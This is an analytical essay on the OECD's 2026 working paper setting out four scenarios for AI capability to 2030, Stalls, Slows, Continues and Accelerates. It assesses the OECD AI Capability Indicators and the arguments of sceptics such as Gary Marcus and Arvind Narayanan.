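# The OECD's Four Scenarios for Artificial Intelligence to 2030

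## What the OECD study is and how it measures AI

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, is a working paper about how capable artificial intelligence (AI) could become by 2030. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published it in February 2026. The paper describes four scenarios, which range from AI staying at about its 2025 level to AI matching or surpassing people at most mental work. Each scenario describes a future that the authors consider plausible and that governments can use for planning. The authors do not present any of the four as a prediction or give probabilities.

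In Progress Stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They quickly do many tasks that take a person hours, but they still make things up, and people have to brief them carefully and check their work closely. In Progress Slows, smaller gains produce useful assistants for well-defined computer tasks that would take a person hours or days. In Progress Continues, AI changes as much in the five years to 2030 as in the five before, and AI systems carry out professional projects about a month long if the work is entirely digital. In Progress Accelerates, AI systems match or surpass people in most or all mental abilities and pursue broad goals on their own, though robots mostly still lag behind human workers.

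All four scenarios assume that AI's various abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative speeds, with language well ahead of robotics. Since this could change, the authors add two variants to each scenario, eight in all, in which some abilities improve faster or slower than the rest. In the "Forgetful AI" variant, for example, systems are much better than those of 2025 in most respects but still cannot retain anything new they learn after training.

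### Who wrote it, and its status

The OECD is a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation that works with over 100 countries on economic and social policy. Its Strategic Foresight Unit helps governments think through several possible futures instead of planning around a single forecast. Hamish Hobbs of that unit drafted the study, working with Dexter Docherty of the same unit and with Kasumi Sugimoto, Luis Aranda and Karine Perset of the OECD's division on AI and emerging digital technologies. The sixth author is Rafał Kierzenkowski, the OECD's senior counsellor for strategic foresight.

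The OECD asks in a disclaimer at the front that nobody report the paper as its official view or that of its member countries. It publishes working papers in this series to present preliminary results and stimulate discussion. Hobbs and colleagues make this status slightly less clear in their executive summary by writing that "the OECD" has developed the scenarios. Several national delegations, including those of Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, commented on the paper, but commenting is far from endorsing it.

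Hobbs and colleagues stopped taking in new evidence about what AI could do in October 2025. That cutoff matters more than the study's exact publication date, on which sources disagree. EconPapers, a database of economics papers, lists the study under 3 February 2026, while a media advisory that the OECD (2026) issued ahead of that month's AI summit in New Delhi gives Saturday 7 February.

The OECD's web page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* lists it as a contribution to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The OECD authors thank that report's writing team for discussions and input, and Bengio was one of the experts they interviewed. Because the two publications influenced each other, agreement between them does not count as independent confirmation.

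### Some terms

Most of the systems in the study are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Training sets a model's parameters, the huge set of numbers that determines its output for a given input. In the first stage, pretraining, developers have the model predict each next word in very large amounts of text. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely next time. After enough repetitions, the model can produce fluent text and supply facts on almost any subject its data covered.

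Compute is the computing power used to train a model or run it afterwards. Over the past decade, developers increased parameters, data and compute together, and performance improved in a regular way. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws, though Hobbs and colleagues point out that they describe past data and do not guarantee how the next, larger model will perform. Frontier systems are the most capable systems at any given time.

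Since OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, developers have put increasing effort into reasoning training. The model receives a problem with a known answer, such as a mathematics question, and writes out its working step by step. When the working leads to the correct answer, the training procedure rewards it, which makes similar working more likely. Developers may also reward correct intermediate steps. These models use more compute per answer because they generate many steps before replying. The method needs many problems whose answers a computer can verify, so it suits tasks such as writing a proof or a program that comes with tests better than teaching a student or designing a building, which have no set answer to check against.

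An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human help. It might search the web, open files, write a program, run it and fix the errors. The agents of 2025 often strayed from their goal on long tasks. They also lacked continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills from use after training. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use. Developers work around this by giving the model a long text to use within a session or a store of notes to search, or by retraining it periodically.

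Developers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. One popular benchmark has primary-school arithmetic problems, and another has multiple-choice questions from 57 school and university subjects. Scores are often reported with a human baseline, but what counts as "above human level" depends on which people the test uses for comparison. The baseline for one reading test came from crowd workers with brief training, while the baseline for the 57-subject test is the 95th percentile of people who sit the relevant exams.

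Benchmark questions often end up in the training data, so a model can reproduce the answers from memory, and companies have a commercial reason to tune their models to the best-known tests. Most benchmarks also consist of short, clearly specified tasks with one right answer and no interaction, so they poorly represent what people do at work. The authors still consider benchmarks the best quantitative evidence available. They add a second kind of measure, the OECD's scales of human ability, partly because benchmark scores mean little to people outside the field.

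### How the authors built the scenarios

The authors reviewed the research literature, interviewed experts, and used the usual techniques of strategic foresight: following trends, scanning for early signs of change, mapping the forces that drive a technology, and laying out how it might develop step by step. Each scenario has a narrative, an account of how the world gets there, a precedent from the history of technology, and arguments for and against its plausibility. The authors also extrapolated existing data on the length of tasks AI systems can complete to 2030 under different assumptions. They describe this as a supplement that helps make the scenarios concrete.

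The authors interviewed nine experts, chosen for their deep knowledge of computer science or robotics. Eight work at universities: Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Yoshua Bengio at Montreal, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro at Osaka, and others in Chile, Sweden, Ireland and England. The ninth, Jonas Sandbrink, works at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies and tests advanced AI. The interviews covered eight questions, including what peak performance the experts expected by 2030, what AI would still be unable to do reliably, and whether different abilities would improve together or at different rates.

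The panel is distinguished but very small. Its members come from four continents, a wider spread than in many expert exercises on AI. But none of them works at a company that builds frontier systems, where people see results months before publication. None was included as a forecaster or an economist of technology, although investment and adoption matter in every scenario. The study reports the experts' answers collectively, in phrases such as "some experts", without a count, so readers can learn which disagreements exist among specialists but much less about how common each opinion is.

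A wider group, the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, then commented on the draft scenarios, and the authors revised them. According to the OECD's *AI Futures* page, the group's members come from government, the private sector, academia and civil society, so people from industry may well have had a say at this stage. The authors do not say what the group objected to or what they changed in response.

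### Nine abilities on a scale of one to five

The study describes what AI can do in each scenario using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI with human abilities. The scales come from another part of the OECD, the AI and Future of Skills team in its centre for educational research. The OECD has long measured human skills, above all through PISA, its international tests of 15-year-olds, and the team wants to create something similar for AI. It released a beta version of the scales on 3 June 2025 and asked for criticism.

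*Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (OECD, 2025) explains why the scales are based on human abilities rather than job tasks. Labour economists usually break jobs down into tasks, but a modern economy has many thousands of them, and a single task may require language, eyesight and judgement at once. There are far fewer basic human abilities, and they change very little over time, so a scale that ends at full human ability should stay in use longer than a benchmark, which can become too easy within a year or two. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales over five years, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The OECD's technical report also contains a draft scale for consciousness, which the team left out of the release.

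Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages by keyword. Level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between mark qualitative differences. The team ordered the levels by difficulty for machines, placing what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones. The table gives the scales for language and robotic intelligence, shortened from the full descriptions that the OECD published in 2025.

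| Level | Language | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords in text, in one language, by rules that people wrote. No knowledge of the world. Example: keyword search. | Repeats simple tasks in a fixed, fully known setting, without human contact. Example: robotic vacuum cleaners. |
| 2 | Produces grammatical language in the most widely documented languages, with knowledge from a single body of text. Example: parsing sentences. | Carries out predefined tasks where objects or layout vary somewhat. Example: fruit-picking robots. |
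| 3 | Reliably gets meanings right, with knowledge from many sources and some logic and social reasoning. Improves through further training. Example: scoring essays. | Handles tasks with several loosely defined steps, works with people, copes with new objects or changing light. Example: hospital robots that both transport and clean. |
| 4 | Interprets context, analyses complex subjects with web-scale knowledge, and handles many languages, including some with little written material. Example: dialogue. | Pursues long, complex tasks in changing conditions and recognises its own limits, if less efficiently than a person. Example: a robot that cooks with whatever is in the kitchen. |
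| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour, thinks critically with up-to-the-minute knowledge, picks up any language from a small sample, and learns continuously. Example: describing video automatically. | Works in any unstructured setting, clarifies vague instructions, learns from experience and refuses unethical tasks. Example: home help for people with disabilities. |

The scale for robotic intelligence runs from fixed factory cells to ordinary homes, and a layperson could place a machine on it fairly well. The language scale is harder to apply because each level combines six things: command of meaning and style, the range of speech and text, the number of languages, knowledge, reasoning, and how the system learns. A system may be advanced in one of these and weak in another. The examples are also puzzling, because the scale lists dialogue as a typical task for level 4, yet the experts placed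 ChatGPT, a dialogue system, at level 3.

### The scores for late 2024

The expert group completed its ratings in November 2024. The table's last column draws on the reasons the group gives in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* (2025).

| Ability | What it covers | Score | Systems behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Understanding and producing human language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o, which only just reach the level |
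| Social interaction | Reading social cues and responding to them | 2 | GPT-4o, for its social memory; Sony's robot dog AIBO, for having a body |
| Problem solving | Reasoning in several steps with facts, numbers and logic | 2 | Rule-based programs for logistics planning and for checking designs |
| Creativity | Producing work that is valuable, new and surprising | 3 | Google's game-playing program AlphaZero |
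| Metacognition and critical thinking | Judging one's own reasoning, knowledge and confidence | 2 | Language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Acquiring, storing and retrieving information | 3 | Language models |
| Vision | Interpreting scenes under varied conditions | 3 | Specialised image-recognition systems |
| Physical manipulation | Handling objects | 2 | Robot arms in controlled factories |
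| Robotic intelligence | Acting independently in a natural environment | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

No single system ever had this set of scores, because the group rated each ability by the best performance anywhere in AI. The 3 for creativity comes from AlphaZero, a 2017 program that plays board games, while language models would get a 2. The table gives AI a 2 for problem solving, but *From PISA to AI*, a 2025 OECD blog post, rates language models at 1, below older rule-based software, because they made things up and failed unpredictably. Leaving vision aside, a leading chatbot of 2024 would have matched the table on the other four non-physical abilities.

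The scenarios' starting scores describe a collection of specialized systems, although their narratives describe "AI systems" that write, plan, remember and converse, which suggests one general-purpose system or a family of them. Anyone who reads the table as a description of the best chatbot of 2024 will overestimate that chatbot's starting abilities and underestimate the progress it needs to reach any later score.

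The quality of the evidence also varies from row to row. For vision, the specialists examined 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. The specialists also consulted the literature, surveyed computer scientists and asked ChatGPT to assess the component skills. For metacognition, they used three benchmarks to compare the demands of each question with what language models could answer. For creativity, they had no comprehensive test and relied on example systems. For manipulation, they found 11 benchmark tasks, none of which fully covers levels 4 and 5. Where tests were missing, experts decided the ratings, and the OECD accepts that many researchers may disagree with the results.

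### How good is the yardstick?

The indicators have several advantages for a study addressed to governments. A minister can understand the difference between a robot that picks fruit and one that looks after a disabled person at home, but will learn nothing from a score of 0.893 on a technical test. Nine separate scales also show where capabilities are uneven. A single index of "AI capability" would hide the possibility that software reaches expert level while robots remain clumsy, and several of the study's variants depend on that kind of divergence. And because a system has to perform reliably to earn a level, one impressive demonstration cannot raise the score.

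The drawback is that the scale is coarse. A system that barely reaches level 3 on language gets the same score as a much better one that falls just short of level 4. Hobbs and colleagues run into this problem in the Progress Slows scenario, where they list the change since 2025 as "<1" for five of the nine abilities, which indicates some improvement but not how much. Much of the economic value of AI may lie in gains within a level, such as when a system that gets a routine task right four times out of five starts to get it right nearly always.

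The OECD's 2025 report also gives two versions of the rule for awarding a level. In one chapter, the OECD requires a system to possess "most aspects" of a level consistently and reliably. In the next, it writes that AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that point, though any particular system may lack some. The models of 2024 scored 3 for language under the "most" version, despite weak analytical reasoning, invented facts and an inability to learn during use, but they would have stayed at 2 if all aspects had been required.

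The nine scores are also not independent of one another. The upper levels for language, problem solving, memory, vision and robotics all require some form of learning from experience. The lack of continual learning can therefore keep several scores low at once, and a breakthrough there could raise them together. Without one, a language model could improve enormously at mathematics, translation and legal analysis and still fall short of the top of the language scale, because its parameters do not change with use. The scales are also inconsistent in how they handle invented facts. These disappear at level 5 of the memory scale, and critical thinking enters the language scale at level 5, but the metacognition scale already requires critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3. The OECD concedes that a future version may need to make these levels consistent.

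In the study, level 5 stands for roughly human ability, but what it requires varies from scale to scale. Level 5 in creativity requires work on a par with that of world-class creators, such as an international bestseller, while the ability of the general population sits at level 4. Level 5 in social interaction includes unlimited memory, and in language it includes learning any language from a small sample, both of which are beyond any human. The example for level 5 in metacognition is much easier to match, since it describes an assistant who finds a file with a name something like "eclipse" and emails it to a colleague, though the formal description of that level is much more demanding. Scores of 5 on every scale therefore do not describe a typical person, an expert or anyone in particular. The OECD lists these shifting baselines among the limitations it wants to fix.

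The scales end at level 5. The OECD distinguishes between doing what people do, but faster or more accurately, and doing things that people cannot do at all. Only the second would require new levels, which the team leaves to possible future extensions. A system can be faster or more accurate than people and still score low because it is narrow. The planning programs that scored 2 for problem solving, for example, were superhuman within their field.

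This does little harm for most of the range, but it becomes a problem at the upper end, where Hobbs and colleagues include a variant called Superintelligence and have to rate it ">5" on seven of the nine abilities. The same rating covers both a system slightly better than the best human mathematician and one that could do a century's worth of mathematics in a month, although the two would call for very different preparations.

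### An ageing baseline

The ratings were eleven months old at the evidence cutoff and more than a year old when the study appeared. Reasoning training spread across the industry during those months. The expert group examined a preview of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and found it still too brittle to change the problem-solving score. The group left the stronger reasoning models of early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, for the next edition.

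Hobbs and colleagues still used the late-2024 scores. Their table for Progress Stalls repeats the nine numbers exactly and labels the difference as roughly zero "from 2025", while the text beside it describes the systems of 2025. Their appendix shows how much AI systems improved in between. GPT-4o, the model behind two of the late-2024 ratings, answered 42% of the questions correctly on a demanding American school mathematics competition. GPT-5, released in 2025, answered 99.6%, so that test can measure almost no further improvement. On a set of expert-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 86%. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

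The levels are so wide that a panel might have given the same nine ratings in October 2025, but no finding to that effect was available. The rating of 2 for problem solving looks the least secure. Level 3 requires solving mathematical and scientific problems stated in everyday words, like the word problems in standardised exams, and language models missed it mainly because they were unreliable. Level 3 also includes social and ethical reasoning, so competition results alone could not establish whether models had reached it.

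In 2025 the OECD planned to first update the ratings in early 2026, survey experts monthly that year, and work on new tests from 2027. The home page of the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project had no new ratings as of June 2026, and the late-2024 scores appear to be the only ones the OECD has published.

In *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026), the team puts the scales to a new use by comparing the abilities that each occupation requires with those that AI has and calculating the gap. The gap is smallest for clerical and other routine information work, and largest for jobs that depend on judgement in context, understanding other people and taking responsibility. The size of every gap depends on the AI scores used, so gaps calculated from the November 2024 ratings would make the systems of late 2026 look further from human work than they are.

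## The case that progress stalls or slows

The Progress Stalls and Progress Slows scenarios both rest on the suspicion that the methods behind the past decade's gains will yield little further improvement. Hobbs and colleagues asked nine experts what performance they expected by 2030, and the answers matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues. Some also thought a complete plateau was plausible.

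### Progress Stalls

In this scenario, the abilities of the best AI systems level off soon after 2025. By mid-2030 the systems are easier to use, built into more products and more widely used, but barely more capable. They handle short, clearly specified tasks in text, speech, images and video, but they still produce false information and become incoherent on longer tasks. They can analyse a written conversation but cannot take part smoothly in one with several people, so people have to adapt to them. Robots manage simple jobs in tightly controlled settings, or harder ones after long training for a particular place.

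People still have to brief these systems and check their work, and all nine indicator scores stay at their late-2024 levels.

The description of the stalled systems' mathematical ability is already out of date. Hobbs and colleagues write that these systems can do some university-level mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in a plane that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* A plateau that began today would therefore start from a higher level than the one in the study.

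The study describes several ways progress could stall. Larger models and more reasoning training might stop producing gains, or developers might run short of compute and data. No new idea on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, would make up for this. Progress could also stall for non-technical reasons, if investors pull out, the public becomes cautious, or governments halt development, whether deliberately or by accident.

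In favour of this scenario, Hobbs and colleagues cite signs that larger models have brought smaller gains than developers expected, and doubts about whether reasoning training helps much beyond mathematics and programming. They also argue that developers cannot keep raising the compute for reasoning training about tenfold a year, as they had been doing from a low base. By the study's estimates, that pace ends in 2026, when reasoning training approaches the total compute available for training and can then grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. AI research has also gone through "winters" before, when new ideas dried up.

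The study gives its reasons against a stall in two sentences. Researchers will probably find some better algorithms by 2030, as they always have, and scaling still improves models even when the gains are disappointing. The objection is stronger than this brief treatment suggests, because a plateau lasting years would require larger models, reasoning training, longer computation per answer and new algorithms all to yield almost nothing at the same time, whereas a slowdown requires only one or two of them to weaken. Separate technical failures are unlikely to coincide, but a shared cause could produce them together. The obvious candidate is a shortage of money, since all of these sources of progress depend on expensive chips or expensive researchers. A collapse in investment therefore seems more likely than technical limits to cause a real stall.

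### Does AI resemble the airliner?

Hobbs and colleagues cite passenger aircraft as a precedent, whose speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots (a little over 900 kilometres an hour). Drag increases sharply near the speed of sound, which made faster aircraft impractical for passengers.

The precedent shows that a steep trend can run for three decades and then end, even in an industry with plenty of money and talent, but it is a looser parallel to AI. Aircraft engineers knew where the sound barrier was, while nobody has located a similar threshold for AI. The sound barrier was also not an absolute limit. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and supersonic travel failed for commercial rather than physical reasons.

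In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) wonders whether language models will follow the same commercial path as airliners. Raffel recounts how Boeing developed the 747 in the 1960s as a lower priority than its planned supersonic airliner. The supersonic aircraft turned out to be too expensive and too loud, and airliners today still largely resemble the 747. Training costs for language models rise about fivefold a year, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, while existing models are good enough for much of what people ask of them. In one of Raffel's examples, a programmer asked Anthropic's Fable model to fix a small display bug. Fable built a framework for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done better.

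This comparison is more convincing than the OECD's, but it has weaknesses. Supersonic flight did not become much cheaper every year, whereas the compute needed for a given level of AI performance has halved roughly every eight months. Raffel cites that figure as a reason to shrink models, but the same trend also makes the next improvement less expensive. The value of extra capability also may not taper off as the value of extra speed does. Halving the time of an Atlantic crossing saves a passenger a few hours, while a system that no longer needs supervision saves the supervisor's whole working day. Raffel's argument holds best for recipes and two-line fixes, and much less well for research and engineering, where better models can do work that weaker ones cannot.

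The airliner comparison also implies that AI could have most of its effects on daily life after the technology has levelled off, a point the study leaves out. Mass air travel came largely after 1960, when speeds had stopped rising and fares fell, and AI adoption likewise continues in Progress Stalls.

### Progress Slows

In this scenario, AI systems in 2030 are markedly better than those of 2025. They answer expert-level questions on any subject and only occasionally make things up. They handle structured reasoning in mathematics and science at the level of a researcher. They complete computer tasks that would take a person hours or days, correct their own errors, and interact to a limited extent with people or services on the user's behalf.

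AI systems still learn few new skills once in use. Companies partly get around this by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on material from a particular industry or task. Robots mostly stay in laboratories and warehouses because what they learn in simulation transfers poorly to less controlled places. The systems converse fluently with one person and coherently, though at a basic level, with several.

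People do less of the work, but they still define the task, provide context and guidance, and review important decisions, whereas in Progress Stalls they would have to check almost everything.

The language indicator rises from 3 to 4, and those for social interaction, problem solving and metacognition each rise from 2 to 3. The other five improve by less than a level. The 3 for problem solving looks low given the scenario's researcher-level mathematics, perhaps because the score also covers social and ethical reasoning. The scores alone therefore understate the progress in this scenario.

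Hobbs and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing slowdown. As deep learning matures, each increase in scale brings less improvement, so investors see lower returns and developers can afford only smaller increases. Costs make this worse, since each numbered generation of OpenAI's models used about a hundred times more compute than the one before. AI-written text is also spreading across the web and could degrade the training data for later models.

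The OECD paper counters that developers are paying for specialised training in reasoning, social interaction and agent work, which could add up to rapid progress even if each gain is narrow. Given past rates of algorithmic innovation, it would also be reasonable to expect another advance on the level of the transformer within five years. The largest American technology companies are building data centres as though they expect scaling to pay off, although some of that capacity is for serving existing customers.

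The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. None of the scenarios includes a stall. Leaving one out is defensible on the technical evidence, but a financial crash could cause progress to plateau.

### Does AI resemble antibiotics?

The precedent for the Progress Slows scenario is the search for antibiotics. Researchers discovered new ones rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, then more slowly because they had already found the ones that were easy to find with existing methods.

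This fits algorithmic progress in AI well, because new algorithms are also discoveries and researchers may have made the easy ones first. But Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms account for only 5–40% of the improvement in language models' ability to predict text between 2012 and 2023, with the rest coming from more compute, more data and larger models. Developers could make much of their progress by scaling up existing methods, which antibiotic researchers could not do.

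The incentives also differ. Doctors reserve new antibiotics to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, which limits sales, while a developer can sell a new AI model to millions of people on the day of release. AI developers also found a second method, reasoning training, soon after doubts spread about the first one. The antibiotics comparison would fit much better if scaling stopped improving models, because progress would then depend on new ideas alone.

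### Four variants

The table sets the variants of Stalls and Slows beside the scenarios they modify.

| Ability | Stalls | Narrow Tool | Simple Agents | Slows | Simple Robots | Socially-Limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
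| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In "AI as a Narrow Tool", a variant of Progress Stalls, reasoning training makes systems much better at a few things, such as programming and mathematics, but the skill does not carry over to other work. People get theorem provers, aids to medical diagnosis and design tools for new materials, but no system that can string tasks together towards a larger goal. In "Simple AI Agents", problem solving stays the same, but systems become better at noticing what matters and judging their own progress, so they can reliably carry out simple computer jobs for a user and more complex ones in software engineering.

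"Simple Robots" adds a breakthrough in robotics to Progress Slows. Robots in this scenario can carry out multi-step jobs even as lighting, weather or clutter changes. In "Socially-Limited AI", systems discuss social situations well in writing but fail in live ones. They cannot follow group interactions, remember the people involved or keep a consistent persona when someone tries to manipulate them.

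The scores barely separate the Stalls and Slows scenarios. If both Stalls variants came true together, the result would match Socially-Limited AI on every ability except language, where it would be one level lower. This could easily happen, since a good programming agent has to solve problems and also keep track of its own work. Whether Hobbs and colleagues counted that world as stalled or slowed would then depend on a single point on a coarse scale.

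### Sceptics who expect capability to level off

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has argued since March 2022 that deep learning "is hitting a wall". In *CONFIRMED*, he recalls arguing that adding data and compute without changing the basic design would not stop models from making things up or enable them to handle abstractions. By April 2024, he was also arguing that language models had reached diminishing returns, according to *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?*, an essay by a freelance journalist. The following February, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) estimated that around half a trillion dollars had been bet on scaling and concluded that scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence, or AI with the breadth of human ability.

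In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, explains how progress could have slowed while companies kept announcing better models. He writes that developers kept enlarging their models after GPT-4 but gained less from it, and that they then turned to post-training, which refines a finished model for particular kinds of task, and the improvements became more focused. This is close to the Narrow Tool variant. However, Newport is describing a change of method, which leads towards a plateau only if the new method also stops producing gains.

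By April 2026 Marcus no longer disputed that AI had advanced. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus applies the title's description to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and attributes its success to neurosymbolic design, which combines a neural network with explicit rules of the kind programmers write by hand. Marcus's evidence is a part of Claude Code that is largely a conventional IF-THEN structure with 486 branch points. Marcus also counts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as neurosymbolic.

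The observation about the design does not show how much of the improvement comes from the rules. To find out, someone would have to run the same rules with an older and a newer model and compare the results. The OECD's indicators rate what AI can do, whatever its design, so if neurosymbolic systems keep improving, Marcus could be right about pure scaling and the Progress Continues scenario could still come true.

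His financial argument leads more directly to a stall. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published in November, Marcus (2026) argues that companies using similar techniques and data cannot stay ahead of one another, so they cut prices while training becomes more expensive. He cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop. He allows that reliability may be improving, but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. Marcus has been warning since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, and spending has grown enormously since then, so the timing of any crash is very uncertain. The mechanism is still plausible, and it would provide the shared cause that a complete plateau needs.

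### Sceptics who expect slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to arrive slowly "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly" (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, 2025). Their view therefore differs from the claim that progress will stall, though they often appear on lists of AI sceptics. When some people adopted the "normal technology" view because GPT-5 had disappointed them, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a weak release was no evidence for it. The same reasoning implies that the breakthroughs of 2026 don't count against it.

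They divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with the products, and finally whole organisations, professions and laws adapt. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) estimates that the last stage takes decades and has not really begun. Electricity is the precedent. Factory owners gained little when they first swapped their steam engines for electric power, and they took about 40 years to work out that factories should have a completely different layout, with new ways of training and hiring to match.

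Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that AI has gone furthest in programming, which makes it the best place to test this. Narayanan divides the job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can answer for. Writing and debugging was perhaps a third of the work. If AI eliminated that third, an engineer's output would rise by half at most, because the other two thirds would remain. The argument assumes that AI won't also take over the deciding and delivering. That assumption would be harder to defend if a system could carry out a month-long software project, as in the Progress Continues scenario.

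An AI agent that scores 70% on a test might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, which a company could then safely hand over to it. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. Most tests do not distinguish these cases. Narayanan's group measured four aspects of reliability in models that three leading companies released over about two years: consistency, robustness to small changes, the ability to recognise their own failures, and how much damage those failures do. Reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points over that period, while accuracy rose dramatically.

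Reliability matters for the OECD's scenarios because a system has to perform reliably to earn a level on the indicators. If reliability keeps lagging, AI could keep setting benchmark records and still score close to the levels in Progress Slows. This is probably the best current argument for that scenario, and unlike Marcus's, it does not require any method to fail. It is also open to revision, because the measurements do not cover models released after the July 2026 keynote.

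Narayanan also expects AI to remain weaker at work whose results are hard to check, above all creative work. He sees "a very long way to go" to humanlike AI, though he calls his explanations hypotheses. He limits his forecast of gradual change to the time before any sharp break, such as AI systems substantially improving themselves. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list among their most important essays one from June 2024 subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when."

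Slow adoption could also slow progress in capability. If companies take decades to reorganise around AI, its developers may not earn enough in the next few years to pay for ever larger models. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a lag in productivity could weaken investment.

### A stall that begins later

In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI plateaus soon after 2025, but Hobbs and colleagues also allow for a later stall, such as one that follows rapid progress until 2027. The systems of 2026 are already well ahead of those of 2025, so only a later plateau is still possible, unless AI gets worse.

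If AI progress stalled after two more years of rapid gains, the best systems in 2030 would be more capable than the Progress Stalls scenario describes. They would have passed the level of 2025, perhaps reaching that of Progress Slows or beyond, before they stopped improving. Someone who looked only at the indicator scores in 2030 could not tell this apart from five years of slow, steady progress. Expectations for the following years would differ, however, because systems would still be improving only if progress had been slow and steady.

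Rapid progress in 2026 therefore makes the original scenario obsolete, but progress could still stall before 2030. Airliner speeds were also still rising shortly before they levelled off. The study estimates that electricity will begin to limit the growth of training runs only around 2030, and that chip production and data will do so at about the same time or later. A plateau in 2027 or 2028 would more likely come from methods that no longer yield gains or from a loss of investment.

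## The case that progress continues or accelerates

If the methods keep working and the money lasts until 2030, AI will follow one of the study's two faster scenarios. AI advances at its 2020–2025 pace in Progress Continues and faster than that in Progress Accelerates. The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed disagreed widely about Progress Accelerates. Some thought AI could plausibly match or far surpass people by 2030, while others doubted it would do so even within decades.

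### Progress Continues

By mid-2030 in this scenario, AI systems carry out many fully digital professional projects that would take a person about a month, such as building software from start to finish. They work much faster than a person and with high reliability. They also answer expert-level questions accurately on any subject and outclass professionals at many kinds of structured reasoning.

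People set the objective and the limits, but AI systems mostly choose their own steps and deal directly with the other people involved. The systems still lack true continual learning, but better versions of 2025's workarounds, including automatic retraining, let them learn on the job to some extent and remember the people they work with. Robots do some complex jobs outside factories and warehouses, including alongside people, though AI still solves problems less well in physical and complicated social settings than on a computer.

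The OECD paper describes two technical routes to this future. Larger models and more reasoning training could keep producing gains, or new algorithms could compensate if those gains shrink. The scenario also assumes that compute and data will keep growing at current rates, with no serious limit before 2030. Technical breakthroughs could occur even if adoption is slow and public hostility to AI grows.

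Problem solving and metacognition each rise from level 2 in late 2024 to level 4, and the other seven indicators rise by one level. Six of the nine indicators reach 4, while social interaction, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence reach 3. The large rise in metacognition does not fit well with the interviews, in which experts listed metacognition and long-range planning among the abilities they expected to improve more slowly. A system needs both abilities to work for the equivalent of a month without close supervision.

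The UK government's scenarios include a similar middle path, in which AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks and outperforms them in certain fields. This may be close to level 4 across the OECD's scales, although it sounds more advanced, because level 5 often requires more than a typical person can do.

In favour of this scenario, Hobbs and colleagues point out that scaling has produced reliable gains over many orders of magnitude, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 scored substantially higher than earlier models on a range of tests. Even if pretraining has matured, developers have only recently concentrated on reasoning, tool use and memory, where easy improvements may remain. Against it, they argue that even novel methods may not close the gaps in continual learning, metacognition and creativity, and that the returns to extra compute may shrink.

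Part of the scenario for 2030 has already happened. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) lists AI agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, projects that would each take a person weeks or months. But the agents' instructions were unusually precise. Most month-long projects begin with a vaguer aim, and the scenario requires AI to handle many of those too.

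### Moore's law as a precedent

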